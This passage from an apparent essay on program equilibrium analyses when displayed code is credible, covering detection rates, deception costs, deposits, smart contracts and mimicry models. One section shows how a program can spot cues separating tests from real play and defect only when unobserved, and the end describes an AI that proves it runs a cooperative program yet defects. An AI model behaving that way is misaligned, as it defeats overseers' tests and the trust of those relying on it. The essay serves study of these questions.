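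The game theorist Ken Binmore rejected this kind of argument in *Playing Fair* (1994), calling it the transparent disposition fallacy. Gauthier assumes that people can commit to a disposition and that others can detect it, and Binmore denies that rationality guarantees either. As Bachi and colleagues describe it, his complaint is that the argument lacks microeconomic foundations. Their model partly answers this by letting players choose their strategies and then looking for an equilibrium, but it still takes the probability of seeing through an opponent as given.

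The objection applies to $d$ as well. Someone who writes a decoy has every reason to pick the design that the check is worst at catching. The condition must therefore use the detection rate for the least detectable decoy that a player can make. If a check catches 90% of known decoys but a player can write a new one that it catches only 20% of the time, $d$ is 0.2 and cooperation fails.

### When the check covers only one player

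In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a perfect check on one player does not help the players cooperate if the other is unchecked. If the check covers only player 1, player 2 can show any program and still run "always defect". Player 2 will therefore defect, and player 1's best reply is to defect as well.

Nigel Howard's work on *metagames* (1971), which Bachi and colleagues summarise, has the same structure. Player 1 chooses a move, and player 2 chooses a rule for responding to it. If player 2's rule is to cooperate only if player 1 does, player 1 has a reason to cooperate. But player 2 would then do better with a rule that always defects, so this isn't an equilibrium. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium when player 1 can also make its choice depend on player 2's rule, because player 1 can then respond to a change in that rule.

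In other games, a one-sided check can benefit the player it covers. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a player does best by daring while the other yields, which gives the player who dares 7 and the player who yields 2. Suppose player 1 displays and runs a program that always dares, and a perfect check confirms it. Player 2 then gets 2 by yielding or 0 by daring, so it yields if it responds sensibly to what it reads. Player 1 gains the advantage of moving first and having its move seen. Player 2 could display the same program, but player 1 would have no reason to believe that player 2 was running it.

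The trust game needs only one check, because only the second mover can betray the other player. A first mover who knows that the second mover's program will honour trust will choose to trust, and both get 3 instead of 1.

### Can slight noise destroy commitment?

An imperfect check causes a new problem in the trust game, because the first mover may have reason to ignore its alarms. Suppose the first mover trusts the second mover unless the check raises an alarm. An honest second mover averages $3-2f$ and one with a decoy averages $4-3d$, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the second mover does at least as well by being honest whenever $3d-2f$ is at least 1. That is not enough for an equilibrium, because a first mover that is certain the second mover is honest should dismiss any alarm as false and trust anyway. The second mover can then betray it without consequences.

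Kyle Bagwell made this argument in 1995 about markets in which one firm moves first and others observe its choice imperfectly. He assumed that any choice could produce any signal, however rarely. In an equilibrium without randomising, the follower already knows what the leader has chosen, so it ignores the signal and the leader cannot influence it. The only pure equilibria are therefore those of the game in which both players move at the same time. In the trust game, this means that the first mover walks away and each player gets 1, even if the check is 99.9% accurate.

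The argument depends on false alarms, not on missed decoys. If $f$ is exactly zero, an alarm proves that the second mover is using a decoy, and the first mover has good reason to walk away. Honesty is then an equilibrium as long as $d$ is at least 1/3. If honest programs can set off even a few alarms, a first mover that is certain the second mover is honest can treat any alarm as false.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 that such games also have equilibria in which players randomise, and that one of these comes close to the result with perfect observation when the noise is small. They also proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that favours this equilibrium over Bagwell's.

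In the trust game it works as follows. The second mover is honest with probability $h$, which is slightly less than 1, so an alarm might be genuine. The first mover always trusts if there is no alarm, and trusts with probability $w$ if there is one. After an alarm, the first mover must be indifferent between trusting and walking away, which requires the chance that the second mover is honest to be 1/3. The second mover must also be indifferent between honesty and betrayal. These two conditions give

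$$h = \frac{d}{d+2f}, \qquad w = 1 - \frac{1}{3d-2f}.$$

With a detection rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the second mover is honest 98% of the time, and the first mover still trusts the second mover after 66% of alarms. Average payoffs are 2.99 for the second mover and 2.94 for the first, so almost none of the benefit is lost. The first mover continues to use the check because the second mover occasionally betrays.

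Bagwell's argument doesn't undermine cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the check covers both players. Ignoring an alarm there means cooperating, which always lowers a player's payoff by 1, so neither player wants to do it. Players are instead tempted to defect when there is no alarm, and the other player's check deters that. The first mover in the trust game could solve its problem similarly, by displaying a program that walks away after an alarm and submitting to a check itself.

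### Is it better to miss decoys or to flag honest programs?

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) studies how a detector's balance between missed lies and false alarms affects honesty. A sender knows which of two states is true and sends a message about it. A detector then raises an alarm with probability $d$ if the message is false and $f$ if it is true. The receiver sees the message and any alarm, then guesses the state. The receiver wants to guess correctly, and the sender always wants it to guess wrong.

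Pawlick and colleagues call a detector *aggressive* if $d + f$ is more than 1 and *conservative* if it is less. Aggressive detectors encourage truthful messages and conservative ones encourage false messages, even when the difference between $d$ and $f$ is the same. For example, an aggressive detector might have $d$ = 90% and $f$ = 30%, and a conservative one $d$ = 70% and $f$ = 10%. If the receiver minds both kinds of wrong guess equally and is uncertain enough to act on the alarms, the sender tells the truth 75% of the time with the first detector and 25% with the second. In numerical examples, the receiver does best with a detector that makes both kinds of error equally often.

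More accurate detection sometimes helps the deceiver. In an example from Pawlick and colleagues, a network defender mixes real computers with *honeypots*, fake systems that attract and record attackers. The defender can make either kind look like the other, and the attacker may detect this. If honeypots are rare, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, while an attacker with a good detector uses it and sometimes holds back, which spares some of the real computers. The defender does best against the most accurate of three detectors when 10% of the systems are honeypots, and against the least accurate when 40% are.

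These conclusions don't carry over directly to program games, where players may have a common interest in honesty and false alarms can spoil their cooperation. Against an opponent who gains only by misleading, there is no cooperation to spoil. Both example detectors satisfy $3d - 2f \ge 1$, so either would support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But if the agreed program defects after every alarm, honest players average 2.4 with the aggressive detector and 2.8 with the conservative one. A check that is good enough to deter decoys should therefore also avoid accusing honest players.

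### Simulations with partly transparent programs

Duclaux and colleagues use computation to test how much programs must know about each other before they cooperate. Their Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3, 2, 0 and −1, the standard payoffs with 1 subtracted from each, so the incentives are the same. Their eight programs include ones that always cooperate or always defect, several that simulate their opponent against test programs, and DupocBot, a version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length.

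Under full transparency, the first case examined, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which both players cooperate with probability 1, 11/18 or 0. Under *replicator dynamics*, in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than the average, all 1,000 randomly chosen starting populations ended in full cooperation. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9, and no other program appears in all of these equilibria.

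*The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation* (Levine and Pesendorfer, 2005) considers a related process in which players are matched at random and strategies spread more by imitation than by innovation. A player's strategy may depend on the opponent's type. For example, players may cooperate only with opponents of their own type.

To model partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a list of the probabilities that it is facing each of the eight programs. Programs that resemble the true opponent get higher probabilities. One version measures resemblance by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other compares the structure of their source code. The *transparency level*, from 0 to 1, measures how much uncertainty about the opponent's identity the list removes on average.

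Each program also has a *caution level*. At a level of 0.8, it cooperates only if it assigns a probability of at least 80% to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew that opponent's identity. The table shows the lowest transparency level, in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
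| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual defection remained an equilibrium throughout, but every simulated population at or above the threshold reached full cooperation. Populations below it almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were in a few narrow ranges in the behavioural version, where populations cycled and both players cooperated about 20% of the time.

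The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about logic. The outcome of some match-ups depends on whether a program can prove, within its length limit, that another program's search has failed. Nobody knows whether it can, and the table assumes it can't. If it can, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but also in some separate ranges at lower levels, so there is no single threshold.

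The figures also depend on how the programs use their information. The opponent's true program fully determines the probabilities that a program receives, and at any transparency level above zero, that true program has the highest probability. A program that picked the most likely opponent would therefore always be right at those levels, but the library contains no such program. So a designer can't use the table to work out how much information is safe to release, or how much is needed, when players can write cleverer programs. The thresholds also aren't detection rates for decoys, because a player in these simulations can influence what its opponent learns only by changing the program it runs.

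DupocBot is guaranteed not to be exploited when it reads its opponent's true code. Partial transparency also weakens this guarantee, because the opponent may not be one of the programs on which DupocBot based its decision to cooperate.

### Is a single measure of similarity enough?

Players may need only a little of the right information about each other to cooperate. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues let programs observe only one number, which measures how different the two programs are. They prove a folk theorem showing that, roughly, this number allows all the cooperative outcomes that full transparency does. They also use machine learning to find cooperative equilibria in games with more complicated moves.

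This works even when the number is noisy, as a small original example shows. Each program is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Each player observes the gap between the two tolerances plus a random error drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is no more than its own tolerance. If both tolerances are 1, both players always cooperate and get 3.

If player 1 lowers its tolerance to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1. Player 2 then cooperates only if its error is at most 0.9, which happens 90% of the time. Player 1 faces the same gap with a lower tolerance, so it cooperates 80% of the time. Its average payoff is $1 + 3(0.9) - 0.8 = 2.9$, which is less than before. A larger reduction lowers its payoff further. If it lowers its tolerance to 0, both players always defect and each gets 1.

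Player 2 usually can't tell that player 1 has deviated. A total above 1 would prove it, but if player 1 cuts its tolerance to 0.9, player 2 sees such a total only 10% of the time. Cooperation survives because even a small move towards defection makes the other player slightly more likely to defect. But the number must be based on the programs that run. If it were based on the programs shown, player 1 could show a tolerance of 1, defect every time and get a payoff of 4.

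### Tests that a program can recognise

A *black-box test* runs a program on chosen inputs and records what it does, without looking at its code. Duclaux and colleagues require that the program be unable to distinguish such tests from the real game. A simple original calculation shows that this condition is strict.

Suppose a player must let its opponent test the running program $k$ times before a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and the program starts afresh each time. The opponent will cooperate in the real game if the program cooperates in every test. Otherwise the opponent will defect, and both will get 1. When tests look exactly like the real game, a single test is enough to deter defection. A program that always defects will fail the test, and one that defects at random with a small probability $y$ gains $y$ on average in the real game but loses about $2y$ by sometimes failing the test.

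Now suppose the program can look for a cue, such as an unusual time of day or an unusually detailed input, that is more common in the real game. The cue appears with probability $a$ in the real game and $b$ in each test. If the program defects with a small probability $y$ when it sees the cue, it gains about $ay$ by defecting in the real game. It fails a test with probability of about $kby$, and each failure costs it 2. The tests therefore deter it only if $2kb \ge a$, or

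$$k \ge \frac{a}{2b}.$$

Defecting more often on the cue doesn't help the deceiver once this condition holds. If the cue appears in half of all real games and 5% of tests, five tests are enough. If it appears in only 1% of tests, 25 tests are needed.

The program cooperates when the cue is absent and defects when it is present. If the cue never appears in a test, the program passes every time, so its detection rate is zero however many tests the tester runs. With a cue that appears in half of all real games, it averages 3.5, while an honest program gets 3. Its owner needs only one feature of the real game that the tester can't reproduce, and the program needn't be good at recognising tests in general.

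## When does the cost of deception make displayed code credible?

Even if no check can reveal a decoy before the players move, a player may run the code it shows because running anything else would cost too much. Kartik mentions three sources of such costs in human communication: penalties after an audit, the time and money needed to falsify evidence, and a dislike of lying. A player who shows a decoy might likewise be fined, or have to pay for a second program and keep it hidden.

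The worked examples below are original and use the standard payoffs, except where they name a source.

### A cost that both players know

Suppose both players know that running a decoy costs its owner $k$. Each player then has three sensible choices: display and run CliqueBot, display CliqueBot but always defect, or display and run a program that always defects. The table shows a player's payoff for each choice.

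| | Opponent runs CliqueBot | Opponent uses a decoy | Opponent defects openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Uses a decoy** | 4 − k | 1 − k | 1 − k |
| **Defects openly** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 3 is at least $4-k$, so $k$ must be at least 1. With other payoffs the condition is

$$k \ge T - R.$$

The cost of deception only has to offset what the deceiver gains by cheating a cooperator, not the victim's loss, which is 3 here.

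If $k$ is more than 1, CliqueBot earns more than a decoy against every opponent in the table. Once players rule out decoys, CliqueBot also does at least as well as open defection. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but a player loses nothing by switching from it to CliqueBot.

A cost $k$ between 0 and 1 achieves very little. Apart from open defection, the only symmetric equilibrium among these choices is for each player to run CliqueBot with probability $k/3$, use a decoy with probability $2k/3$ and otherwise defect openly. The players then cooperate occasionally, but each still averages 1, the same as when both defect openly.

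In the cooperative equilibrium, neither player incurs the cost $k$. A player therefore benefits from having a high cost, provided its opponent knows that cost and has a high one too. If player 2 can use decoys at no cost, it will defect whatever player 1's cost is, so player 1 will defect as well.

Costs can also make up for a weak check. If a check before play catches decoys at rate $d$ and flags honest programs at rate $f$, honesty is the better choice when

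$$3d - 2f + k \ge 1.$$

A check that catches only 20% of decoys is too weak by itself to make displayed code credible, even if it never raises a false alarm. Combined with a deception cost of 0.4, it is just strong enough.

### When players don't know each other's costs

The cost of a decoy may depend on its owner's conscience, technical skill or local laws, and the opponent may know none of these. Suppose each player's cost is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 5 and is known only to that player. All players display CliqueBot, and each runs it with probability $x$.

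If using a decoy costs a player $k$, that player averages $3x$ by running CliqueBot and $1+3x-k$ by using a decoy. The 20% of players whose cost is below 1 therefore use decoys, and the other 80% run CliqueBot. Both players in a match run CliqueBot, and so cooperate, 64% of the time.

Now suppose a decoy costs its owner something only if the other side was in fact deceived, meaning that the opponent ran CliqueBot and cooperated. In Sobel's terms, the first version puts a cost on lying and this one puts a cost on deception. A decoy now averages $1+3x-kx$, so a player is honest only if

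$$k \ge \frac{1}{x}.$$

When fewer players are honest, a deceiver meets fewer victims and so pays less on average. More players then choose to deceive. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 5, the share of honest players must satisfy

$$x = 1 - \frac{1}{5x}, \quad\text{or}\quad 5x^2 - 5x + 1 = 0.$$

The solutions are about 72% and 28%. The higher one is a stable equilibrium, while the lower one is unstable. If slightly more than 28% of players were honest, the cost of deception would rise and others would become honest too. If slightly fewer were honest, the opposite would happen. Players would leave 28% even if nothing disturbed them, because CliqueBot would average only 0.83 and they could get 1 by defecting openly.

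Total defection is also an equilibrium. When nobody cooperates, nobody is deceived, so even a player strongly averse to deception loses nothing by using a decoy.

The next table shows how the highest equilibrium rate of cooperation depends on the largest possible cost, if costs are spread evenly from 0.

| Largest possible cost | Every decoy costs its owner | Only successful deception costs |
|---|---|---|
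| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 89% |

In the first version, cooperation is possible once the largest cost of deception reaches 1.5. In the second, that cost must reach 4, and below 4 only defection is possible. At exactly 4, half the players can cooperate, so a small fall in the costs of deception can end cooperation abruptly.

#### A published model with private costs

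The second version resembles the model in *Communication and cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Bahel, Ball and Sarangi, 2022), where players communicate before a Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who sends a message of conditional cooperation and then deceives the other suffers a cost, and only that player knows how large it is. Bahel and colleagues prove that a single symmetric equilibrium maximises cooperation. In it, players cooperate less often when the gain from lying is larger or when being deceived hurts more.

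The example with costs from 0 to 5 shows why both matter. With general payoffs, a player is honest if

$$k \ge (T-R) + \frac{1-x}{x}\,(P-S).$$

The first term is what a player gains by cheating a cooperator. The second reflects what an honest player loses by cooperating with deceivers. If the payoff for defecting alone rises from 4 to 4.5, the highest cooperation rate falls from 72% to 50%. If instead the payoff for cooperating alone falls from 0 to −1, cooperation disappears.

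Bahel and colleagues also find that cooperation may decrease as a population starts to value honesty more. In the simple example, higher costs of deception never lower the highest cooperation rate, but this finding is a reason not to assume that the same holds generally. They also extend their model to cover players who gain some benefit from lying and the effect of audience size.

### Deposits

Players without a natural cost of deception can create one. Suppose each hands a deposit $F$ to a third party before play. Afterwards an investigation exposes any decoy with probability $p$, and its owner then loses the deposit. A decoy earns $4-pF$ on average against CliqueBot, so honesty is worthwhile if

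$$pF \ge 1.$$

If the investigation exposes half of all decoys, a deposit of 2 is enough. If it exposes 1%, the deposit must be 100. A player that can deposit only 5 needs an investigation that exposes at least 20% of decoys.

If a check before play exposes a player's deception, the only penalty is that the opponent defects, which limits how much the deceiver can lose. Players can set a deposit, forfeited on exposure, as large as they can afford, so even a small chance of exposure may be enough to deter deception.

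Mistakes raise the required deposit. If an honest player loses its deposit with probability $g$, the condition becomes

$$(p-g)F \ge 1.$$

With $p$ at 10% and $g$ at 2%, the deposit must be at least 12.5 to deter decoys. At that deposit, honest players lose 0.25 on average and are left with 2.75. If $g$ were 8%, the deposit would have to be at least 50, and honest players would lose at least 4 on average, which is more than they could gain by cooperating. With the smallest deposit that deters decoys, honest players do at least as well as they would by defecting openly only if $p$ is at least $1.5g$.

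The third party could give a lost deposit to the opponent. Two honest players would then lose nothing on average, because each would sometimes receive the other's deposit by mistake. But each would also have a reason to accuse the other falsely.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the victim of a decoy can detect the deception as soon as it sees its payoff of 0. CliqueBot cooperates when it reads CliqueBot's text, so an opponent that displayed that text and then defected must have run different code. It is harder to convince the holder of the deposit, who may see neither the moves nor the payoffs.

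#### Collateral without a judge

In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo (2026) design a deposit scheme for this situation. A *smart contract* is a program that a network of computers stores and runs on a blockchain, where anyone can read its code. Their contract holds the players' deposits but can't observe the game, so it relies on the players' reports.

The scheme works as follows:

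1. Both players pay deposits into the contract.
2. The contract publicly recommends a pair of moves, which it may choose at random.
3. The players make their moves in the base game.
4. Both players report at the same time whether the other followed the recommendation.
5. The contract destroys the deposit of any player whom the other reports for misbehaviour, and returns the rest.

Each player's deposit equals its highest payoff in the game, minus its lowest payoff from any pair of moves the contract might recommend, plus 1. If the contract always recommends mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is $4-3+1=2$. A player who defects and loses its deposit ends up with 2 instead of 3.

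Hubáček and Yeo prove that following the recommendations and reporting honestly is an equilibrium if the contract recommends only Pareto-optimal pairs of moves. The players then have no reason to agree on a different plan, since no other pair of moves would help one without hurting the other. Mutual cooperation is Pareto-optimal. In their example, the game of Chicken, the contract tells both players to yield, which gives each 6. Each player deposits 10 coins, so a player who dares instead gets 7 but loses 10. The general formula would require a deposit of only 2.

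The scheme depends on what a cheated player reports. Each player's deposit depends only on the other's report, so a victim does equally well by reporting the truth or hiding it. A defector could therefore offer the victim a small payment for a favourable report. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers new agreements only between players who have followed the plan so far.

Hubáček and Yeo study a related danger, in which a player threatens to have the other's deposit destroyed unless the other pays. The threat is normally ineffective, since the victim can't be sure of getting the deposit back even after paying. But the extortioner can lock a larger sum in a second smart contract, which returns the money only if the extortioner keeps its word. The second contract leaves public evidence, however, and the victim can threaten the extortioner in turn, because the extortioner can't recover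 the locked money until the victim responds.

They assume that players start with only enough funds to cover their deposits, that everyone's identity is known, and that victims can go to court. Under these assumptions, the scheme is safe from this kind of extortion if every recommendation gives both players the same payoff. If recommendations can give players different payoffs, extortion may succeed, but legal fees limit how much the extortioner can demand.

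The contract makes the recommended moves worth playing whatever code produces them, so it doesn't need to inspect the players' programs. Players who can use such a scheme don't need to display any code, but they need to trust that the contract's own code will run as written.

### When exaggeration is costly but expected

Most displays allow different degrees of exaggeration. Kartik studies a sender whose type is a number from 0 to 1 and who wants the receiver to overestimate it. A sender of type $t$ that claims to be type $t'$ incurs a lying cost of $kC(t',t)$, where $k$ measures how costly lying is in general and $C$ rises faster and faster as the lie gets bigger.

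In the equilibria he concentrates on, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver expects this and corrects for it, so the exaggeration doesn't systematically mislead the receiver. Senders still bear the cost of lying because the receiver would also discount a truthful claim, and so would judge a truthful sender to be worse than it is.

Senders with low types exaggerate by different amounts, so the receiver can work out their types. Senders with types near the top have little room to exaggerate, so they make the same few claims. This pooling becomes negligible as the cost of lying grows very large, but it never disappears entirely. When that cost is close to zero, many senders pool on extremely inflated claims.

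CliqueBot's text is a claim of this highest kind. In the example with private costs, a player cannot promise more than it does by displaying the program everyone has agreed on. Players with high and low costs therefore all display that program, and a reader learns nothing about which kind of player it faces.

#### Costs that depend on being believed

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, argue that dishonesty should be costly only if it distorts someone's beliefs. In their model, the sender's cost depends on the distance between the belief its message creates and the belief the expected message would have created. In Kartik's model, the cost depends only on the truth and the message.

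Their introductory example has a state that is 1 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0. The receiver acts only if it thinks that 1 is at least as likely as 0. The sender knows the state and gets 1 if the receiver acts, whatever the state is. How well the sender does depends on the cost of deception:

- If deception is free, the receiver ignores the sender and never acts, so the sender gets 0.
- If the cost equals the change in the receiver's belief, the sender can credibly reveal the state. Claiming 1 when the state is 0 would gain 1 but also cost 1. The receiver acts a third of the time, so the sender averages 1/3.
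- If the cost is infinite, the sender can commit to any rule for choosing messages. It does best by always saying "1" when the state is 1 and half the time when it is 0. A receiver who hears "1" then thinks the two states equally likely and acts, so the sender averages 2/3.

The cost of deception therefore determines how far the sender can commit itself. As this cost rises, the model moves from cheap talk to full commitment. When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, as here, Eilat and Neeman show that a lower cost always hurts the sender. In equilibrium the sender doesn't deceive, but it still benefits from the high cost of doing so.

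A cost that applies only when a decoy changes readers' beliefs protects existing trust but can't create it. If readers ignore all displays, as in the total-defection equilibrium above, a decoy changes nobody's beliefs and so costs nothing. A penalty on every decoy, believed or not, does more to help players escape that equilibrium.

Eilat and Neeman also describe a model by Nguyen and Tan in which a sender announces an experiment and can then secretly change its result at a cost. The sender benefits from having the results that are hardest to fake lead to the beliefs it most wants the receiver to hold. Players in a program game might similarly agree on a program that is costly to replace, for example because its owner also uses it for other work.

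### Secret handshakes and mimics

In a large population, successful programs may spread by imitation even if nobody works out an equilibrium. In 1990 Arthur Robson described how cooperation could begin in such a population. Some newcomers, or mutants, carry a signal that the others lack. They cooperate with anyone who has it and defect against everyone else. Robson called this the *secret handshake*.

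CliqueBot works the same way, with its text as the signal. If CliqueBots make up a share $h$ of the population and the rest defect openly, CliqueBots average $1+2h$ while defectors get 1, so CliqueBots spread.

A mimic can then exploit CliqueBots by displaying their signal and always defecting. If signals are free to copy, the mimic earns $1+3h$, which is more than CliqueBots earn whenever $h$ is above zero. Mimics therefore replace CliqueBots, and everyone goes back to earning 1. As Bachi and colleagues explain, Robson's mutants can achieve cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma only temporarily.

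Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, study what happens after mimics have made a handshake worthless. A group with a new handshake can invade the mimics, until new mimics copy that one too, so the population cycles between cooperation and defection. Programs can change their handshake easily. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so a copy with one extra space can't cooperate with the original, but it does have a new handshake.

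In their working paper, Wiseman and Yilankaya find that cooperation occurs half the time on average in the limit as mutations become rare. The published version, *Cooperation, secret handshakes, and imitation in the prisoners' dilemma* (2001), claims only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time. In the working paper's simulations, which allow more frequent mutations, cooperation can last for long periods. It does best when mutual cooperation has a much higher payoff than mutual defection and defecting alone gains little, though in some cases a higher payoff for defecting alone leads to more cooperation.

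#### What if mimicry has a price?

If copying the signal lowers a mimic's payoff by $k$, the earlier payoff table still applies, with mimics taking the place of the players who use decoys. When $k$ is more than 1, mimics earn less than CliqueBots and can't invade them. When $k$ is between 0 and 1, the population can cycle even without new handshakes. CliqueBots replace open defectors, mimics replace CliqueBots, and open defectors replace mimics, because the defectors get the same payoffs without losing $k$.

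Physics Today's *The cost and benefit of deception* describes simulations of a similar contest, with up to 36 million players on a grid. Conditional cooperators cooperate unless they detect a defector, while deceptive defectors avoid detection at a cost. In one run, cooperators first spread at the expense of ordinary defectors, then lost ground to deceptive ones. Deception sometimes became more effective when its cost increased.

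The simple model suggests how this might happen. All three types earn the same when CliqueBots make up $k/3$ of the population, mimics $2k/3$ and open defectors the remaining $1-k$. At this balance, a higher cost goes with more mimics because it leaves more CliqueBots in the population, and they keep down the open defectors that compete with the mimics. A well-mixed population spirals away from this balance under replicator dynamics, so this is only a clue to what happens on a grid. But it does show that raising the cost of deception slightly needn't make deception rarer.

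### When it is costly to look closely

Cooperators may be able to recognise mimics by scrutinising them. In a 1987 paper, Robert Frank considered the case where this scrutiny takes effort. Honest people and deceivers can then coexist, and the calculation below shows how with the standard payoffs.

Let a share $r$ of the population be honest and the rest be deceivers. An honest player can pay $s$ to learn its opponent's type. If it pays, it cooperates only with honest opponents and averages $1+2r-s$. If it doesn't, it cooperates with everyone and averages $3r$. Scrutiny is therefore worthwhile if

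$$s < 1 - r.$$

When deceivers are common, honest players look closely and deceivers get only 1. Honest players then spread, as long as they are common enough to recover the cost of scrutiny. When deceivers are rare, honest players stop looking closely because it isn't worth the cost. Deceivers then earn 1 more than honest players and spread. The population tends towards $r = 1-s$, where honest players are indifferent between looking closely and not.

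If scrutiny lowers a player's payoff by 0.25, for example, the population tends towards 75% honest players and 25% deceivers. About 44% of honest players then scrutinise their opponents, and both types have an average payoff of 2.25. But honest players can't become established if they start with less than 12.5% of the population, since they meet each other too rarely to make up for the payoff they lose through scrutiny.

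Frank's broader theory relies on visible emotions that are hard to fake. One objection is that evolution could produce better fakes. Heller and Mohlin (2019) raise this objection in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* against models in which people can observe one another's preferences, so they let the ability to deceive evolve too.

### When can a population resist deception?

In Heller and Mohlin's model, each individual has preferences and a level of sophistication. The preferences may differ from the material payoffs that determine which types spread. For example, a selfless individual may prefer to cooperate even when defecting would give it a higher material payoff. Level 1 has no cost, and each higher level $n$ has a cost of $k_n$.

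When an individual at level $n$ meets one at level 1, it deceives the other with probability $q(n,1)$. A successful deceiver learns its opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If deception fails, or both individuals have the same level, each sees the other's preferences and they play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

Heller and Mohlin define the *effective cost of deception* as

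$$c = \min_{n \ge 2} \frac{k_n}{q(n,1)}.$$

Let $c$ be the lowest cost per successful deception of a naive opponent. A population is stable if no small group of newcomers can do better than the existing members. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a stable population provably exists if and only if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is at most $c$, and everyone in such a population cooperates. With the standard payoffs the gain is 1, so a stable population requires $c$ to be at least 1.

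The following made-up figures show how the condition works:

| Level | Cost | Chance of deceiving level 1 | Cost divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 50% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.9 |

If higher levels cost more than 0.9, the effective cost is 0.9 and cooperation isn't stable. If level 4 cost 1.1 instead, the effective cost would be 1.1 and cooperation would be stable. The method of deception with the lowest cost in the table usually fails, so it isn't the most dangerous one.

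#### Why the condition works

To show that a high enough cost protects cooperation, Heller and Mohlin construct a population at level 1. Its members are willing to cooperate with a cooperator but strictly prefer to defect against anyone else. Newcomers at level 1 can't hide their preferences, so they can't get more than 3 from the existing members. A newcomer at level $n$ gets at most 4 when it deceives someone and at most 3 when it fails. Its average is therefore at most

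$$3 + q(n,1) - k_n,$$

which is no more than 3 if $k_n$ is at least $q(n,1)$. When $c$ is at least 1, this holds at every level.

Conversely, if $c$ is below 1, then at some level the chance of deceiving a cooperator exceeds the cost. A newcomer at that level can defect when it deceives its opponent and cooperate when it doesn't. It earns more than 3 on average, so its type spreads.

A version of the secret handshake explains why stable populations must cooperate. If members of a type did badly when they met each other, newcomers could do better by copying their behaviour towards everyone else but cooperating among themselves. Once everyone cooperates, sophistication brings no benefit, so only level 1 survives and the stable population contains no deceivers. The cost of deception still determines whether such a population can exist.

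If the cost of deception is too low, no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population may then cycle endlessly between naive cooperators and a mix of people at different levels who behave less efficiently.

#### How well does the model fit decoys?

A deceiver in this model knows whether it has succeeded, so it loses nothing beyond $k_n$ when an attempt fails. The owner of an ordinary decoy doesn't know whether its opponent's check has raised an alarm. If the owner always defects, it gets only 1 whenever the check catches the decoy. If there are no false alarms, a decoy that escapes detection 80% of the time is therefore unprofitable once it costs 0.4, whereas it would take a cost of 0.8 to deter Heller and Mohlin's deceivers.

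Heller and Mohlin also assume that victims believe what a successful deceiver tells them about how it will behave, even if nobody in the population ever behaves that way. They defend this assumption by suggesting that each deceiver tells a different story, so victims can't learn from experience which stories to distrust. This may be true of long and unfamiliar programs, but it is less plausible for a standard text such as CliqueBot's, because readers could learn how often players who display it go on to defect.

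An extension of the model comes closer to CliqueBot by letting preferences depend on the opponent's type. Individuals can then cooperate only with their own kind. A population may also protect itself by paying to be harder to fool. If everyone is at level $n$, what matters is the extra cost of deceiving that level:

$$c(n) = \min_{m > n} \frac{k_m - k_n}{q(m,n)}.$$

Suppose level 1 is easy to fool, but level 2 costs 0.5 and the effective cost of deceiving it is more than 1. Then a population at level 2 can cooperate stably, and each member gets 2.5 net of the 0.5. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such defences are worthwhile only if they cost less than 2, the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. These preferences can also stabilise inefficient outcomes in other games, because individuals may punish anyone who isn't of their type.

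Heller and Mohlin also study another extension, in which individuals who aren't deceived see each other's type only with probability $p$ and otherwise learn nothing. They find that if $p$ is even slightly below 1, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is never stable, however high the cost of deception.

This result looks much harsher than that of Bachi and colleagues, whose players can cooperate fully when they learn each other's strategies only a third of the time. However, Bachi and colleagues ask only whether a single player would gain by changing its strategy, while Heller and Mohlin ask whether the population can resist every small group of newcomers, under every pattern of play that might follow their arrival. In Heller and Mohlin's extension, individuals also have preferences only over moves, so they can't simply decide to cooperate with their own type.

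## What can be checked about a running program in practice?

A player who wants to rely on another player's displayed code needs evidence for three separate claims:

1. The player executed the displayed code.
2. The code's output was the move the player actually made.
3. No other program influenced that move.

Most techniques are good at supporting the first claim, but cooperation depends just as much on the other two.

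Suppose player 1 displays CliqueBot and actually runs it. CliqueBot reads player 2's CliqueBot and outputs "cooperate", and player 1 sends player 2 a genuine proof of this. Player 1 then ignores the output, defects and gets 4. In a comment on the online essay *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon describes an AI system that does the same with DUPOC, the proof-searching program introduced earlier as DupocBot. In his view, an agent can prove that it has a cooperative program, but it also needs to prove that it *is* that program.

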